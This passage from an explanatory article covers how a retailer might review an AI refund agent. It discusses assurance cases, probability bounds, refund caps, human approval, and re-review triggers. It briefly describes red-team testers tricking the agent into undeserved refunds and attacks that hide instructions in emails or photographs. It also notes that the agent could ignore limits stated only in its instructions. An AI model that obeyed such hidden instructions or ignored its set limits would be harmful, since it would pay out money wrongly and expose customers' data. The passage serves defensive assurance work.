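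|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly decides fewer than 1% of ordinary requests | No wrong decisions in 3,000 representative emails, with the filter on | The 95% upper bound is about 0.1% | The mix of requests changes |
| No email can send money to a new card | A review of the payment tool's code, and attempts to make it pay another card | The tool takes the card from the order database and has no way to accept another | Someone changes the tool or the database |
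| Thieves can rarely talk the agent into an undeserved refund on the original card | Three successes in two weeks of attacks by skilled testers | The testers knew more about the agent than most thieves would | A thief finds a better attack |
| The agent stays within its permissions | Logs of every test run | Reviewers compared each action with the list of permitted actions | The agent gets a new tool |

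The third claim is the weakest, because the retailer hasn't defined "rarely" and the evidence depends on how good the testers were. A reader could easily miss this in two long reports that both end in "pass".

An assurance case can still leave out something important, because it requires evidence only for the claims that someone has written down. The method also sets no pass marks, since Kapusta and colleagues leave performance levels, acceptable risks and test methods to the developers. They say that military programmes will need more detail before they can use the framework.

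### How sure can the retailer be of both claims?

If each of two claims has at most a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 10%. Therefore

P(both claims are true) ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90

If two claims each have a 5% chance of being false, the probability that both are true is at least 90%, whether or not the claims are related. It is 90.25% if they are independent, and could be as high as 95% if one mistaken assumption would make both false together. With ten such claims, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, and restoring it to 90% would require reducing each claim's chance of being false to 1%.

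A performance review can provide roughly this kind of number. Strictly, a 95% upper bound describes how often the method gives a high enough bound. Further assumptions are needed to turn it into the probability that a particular claim is true. But if the test emails resemble next month's mail, the retailer has a reasonable basis for an estimate.

Security claims rarely have such a basis, because nobody can draw a representative sample of future attackers or of attacks that haven't been invented yet. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish threats that engineers designed a system to withstand from threats outside the design, which include dangers the engineers dismissed and dangers they never thought of. Security controls can also weaken as attackers and technology improve. Bloomfield and colleagues don't discuss the 5% calculation, but their points help explain why a security team would struggle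 to defend that figure for a whole year.

Experts can still give their best estimate, as long as the record describes it as a judgment. Suppose the security team estimates a 5% chance that its claim is false, when the true figure is 30%. The guaranteed minimum probability that both claims are true then falls from 90% to 65%, however carefully the performance team worked. The retailer can limit how much it would lose if the security claim is false, rather than argue about whether the figure should be 5% or 30%.

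### Approving with conditions

Suppose the retailer approves Version C on condition that it can't pay more than 50 pounds per refund or make more than 20 refunds a day. The most it can pay out wrongly is

20 refunds × 50 pounds = 1,000 pounds a day

This limit applies whether the agent misreads the policy or a thief deceives it, so the retailer doesn't need to know how likely either is.

The payment tool has to enforce both limits across all customers, because the agent could ignore limits that appear only in its instructions. The calculation covers only money paid out, not how many addresses the agent could reveal or how many honest customers it could wrongly refuse. The total loss also depends on how long a problem goes unnoticed. The retailer could lose 7,000 pounds if someone checks the payments once a week, and 30,000 pounds if someone checks every 30 days.

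The conditions should also state what will stop the agent. Mondaq's commentary recommends separating problems the supplier can fix and retest from events that pause or end the trial. The retailer might allow a fix and a retest if wrong decisions rise to 2%, but switch off the agent immediately if it pays a new card, since the payment tool should make that impossible. The retailer should test the off switch before launch and measure how quickly it works.

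Human approval is another common condition, and its value depends on what share of mistakes the approvers catch. The commentary suggests that this share may be as important to measure as the agent's own error rate. Version B gets 4% of ordinary requests wrong. If staff check every decision and catch 80% of the errors, 0.8% of requests end in a mistake, which meets the retailer's 1% limit. If they catch half, 2% of requests still end in a mistake, which is over the limit.

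A limited launch also produces new evidence, but much more about performance than about security. At 20 refunds a day, the agent makes 300 in 15 days. If staff check them all and find none that it shouldn't have paid, the 95% upper bound on the rate of undeserved refunds is about 1%, assuming the cases are independent and representative. That result is a decent reason to let the agent make more refunds of the same kind, though staff would also have to check a sample of refusals.

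Fifteen days without a theft are much weaker evidence. Perhaps no thief had heard of the agent, or none thought 50 pounds was worth the trouble. Raising the limit to 500 pounds would make an attack ten times as profitable, so the lack of thefts during the trial doesn't show what would happen at the higher limit. The retailer should repeat the attack tests before raising it. For the same reason, the commentary's advice that a successful trial should not lead automatically to full deployment makes sense.

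### One review or two?

Bloomfield and colleagues make a strong case for considering safety and security together in systems that can injure people, based on the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Many of these systems use ordinary hardware and software and often aren't isolated from other networks, although engineers used to assume that special equipment and isolation kept attackers out.

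Bloomfield and colleagues went claim by claim through an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient, to see how much difference an attacker makes. The dangers to the patient stayed the same, but the judgments about how likely they were could change.

Suppose a drug pump has two independent safeguards against an overdose, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. Both should fail together only once in a million uses. But if the same stolen password can switch off both, an attacker can make them fail together at will. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore correct for accidents but doesn't apply to attacks.

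Many of the original claims in the safety case needed more evidence. Supply-chain claims had to cover tampering, and claims about the future had to cover hostile events as well as breakdowns. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a significant portion of the case would have to address security explicitly, so a safety team couldn't just attach the security team's certificate at the end.

Kapusta and colleagues give a similar example from robotics. Penetration testers may look for familiar software flaws without considering that a slightly altered image could mislead the robot's model. A safety board may confirm that the mechanical parts are reliable without asking whether the same image could make the robot move dangerously. Both groups then approve the robot, although nobody has tested how it moves when shown such an image. Separate reviews can also waste developers' time by making them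 repeat tests or rewrite the same report for different offices.

These are good reasons to connect the reviews, but not to merge their verdicts. The slogan means that an insecure system is unsafe, but a secure system may still be unsafe, and safety is only part of performance. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves divide the claim that a system is "safe and secure" into issues of security alone, safety alone and both together, so even an integrated case needs both kinds of specialist.

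A single team doing both reviews would notice some of the overlaps sooner, and it could weigh a defence against the work that defence stops the agent from doing. But if that team misunderstands how the agent will be used, both results will probably be wrong in the same way. A team made up mostly of security engineers might also spend little time on ordinary errors.

Sharing the preparation but keeping the tests and minimum requirements separate seems to be the best compromise. Both teams would work from the same version of the system, list of permissions and assurance case, and the person who signs off on deployment would see two results. In a small company, one person may have to run both reviews, but can still record the results separately.

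The reviewers' independence from the developers also matters. In 2024, NTIA found that organisations' assessments of their own AI were more mature than outside evaluations. Insiders also have better access to the system, but they may be more forgiving. One commenter called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software. NTIA concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough without independent evaluation.

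### How many organisations check first?

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% the year before. The 64% consisted of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once. Roughly a third of organisations had no process.

The survey drew on 804 respondents in 92 countries, including senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB Magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. People who answer a cyber security survey may well work for organisations that take security more seriously than most, so the true figure could be lower. An organisation's process may also lack a serious attack test, and these figures don't cover performance reviews.

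The organisations that check only once have a further problem, because a pass can stop being valid while the system is in use.

### When an approval expires

The Department of War's manual on cyber testing lists 11 kinds of change that should lead testers to reassess a system's cyber risks. Seven involve the system, its suppliers and connections, or its mission. They include new software releases, replacement hardware and changes to other systems that exchange data with it. The other four are newly identified vulnerabilities, new routes of attack, new attack techniques and more capable attackers. Any of these can invalidate a security result even if the system itself hasn't changed.

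The manual applies this list only to cyber testing, but the retailer could use a similar one for both reviews:

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Is the performance result still good? | Is the security result still good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier updates the model that the retailer rents | Retest | Retest |
| The instructions | Developers tell the agent to be more generous with damaged goods | Retest | Retest |
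| The tools | The agent can now issue gift cards | Retest | Retest |
| The users | The retailer opens the agent to business customers | Retest | Retest |
| The refund policy | The return window falls from 30 days to 14 | Retest, because the correct answers have changed | Usually, if nothing else changes |
| Known attacks | Researchers publish a new way to hide instructions in photographs | Yes, for honest requests | Retest |

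Small changes can be the hardest to deal with. Bloomfield and colleagues' outline for a medical device includes a claim that the device a hospital receives is equivalent to the one reviewers tested, which they call tricky to support when digital systems undergo "small" changes. The retailer has the same difficulty with a rented model, because an update the supplier describes as minor could affect the requests that matter. Mondaq's commentary suggests that the contract forbid the supplier to expand the agent's access, connections or independence without the customer's written approval. The retailer could also ask for notice before the model changes.

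Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on an organisation's own examples, needs particular care because it can weaken the model's resistance to hidden instructions. That resistance comes partly from earlier training, and fine-tuning alters the same weights. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes Version C on last year's emails, in which staff nearly always did what the customer asked. The agent might get better at handling returns but also become more willing to follow any request it finds in an email, and a performance test would show only the improvement.

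Kapusta and colleagues expect retraining to be a common modification, and they recommend controlling it and retesting so that old problems don't return. They would also reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Regular reassessment is especially useful for security, because the retailer may not hear about a new attack when it appears. An approval could therefore expire after, say, six months even if nothing seems to have changed, and the retailer could ask someone to follow published attacks in the meantime.

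Repeating both reviews in full after every change would be impractical. If the supplier updates the model monthly and a full review takes three weeks, the retailer would spend most of the year reviewing. After each small change, the retailer could rerun its standard set of ordinary emails and known attacks, which a program can do overnight. It could have skilled testers devise new attacks only when it adopts a new model, adds a tool or raises the refund limit.

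The retailer also needs a plan for the time between a trigger and the new result. If researchers publish a serious attack, the security team may need a week to find out whether it works on Version C. The retailer could switch the agent off until then, or have staff approve every refund. If it leaves the agent running with the 1,000-pound daily limit, it could lose at most 7,000 pounds in wrong payments that week, but the limit would not help if the attack also exposed customers' addresses.
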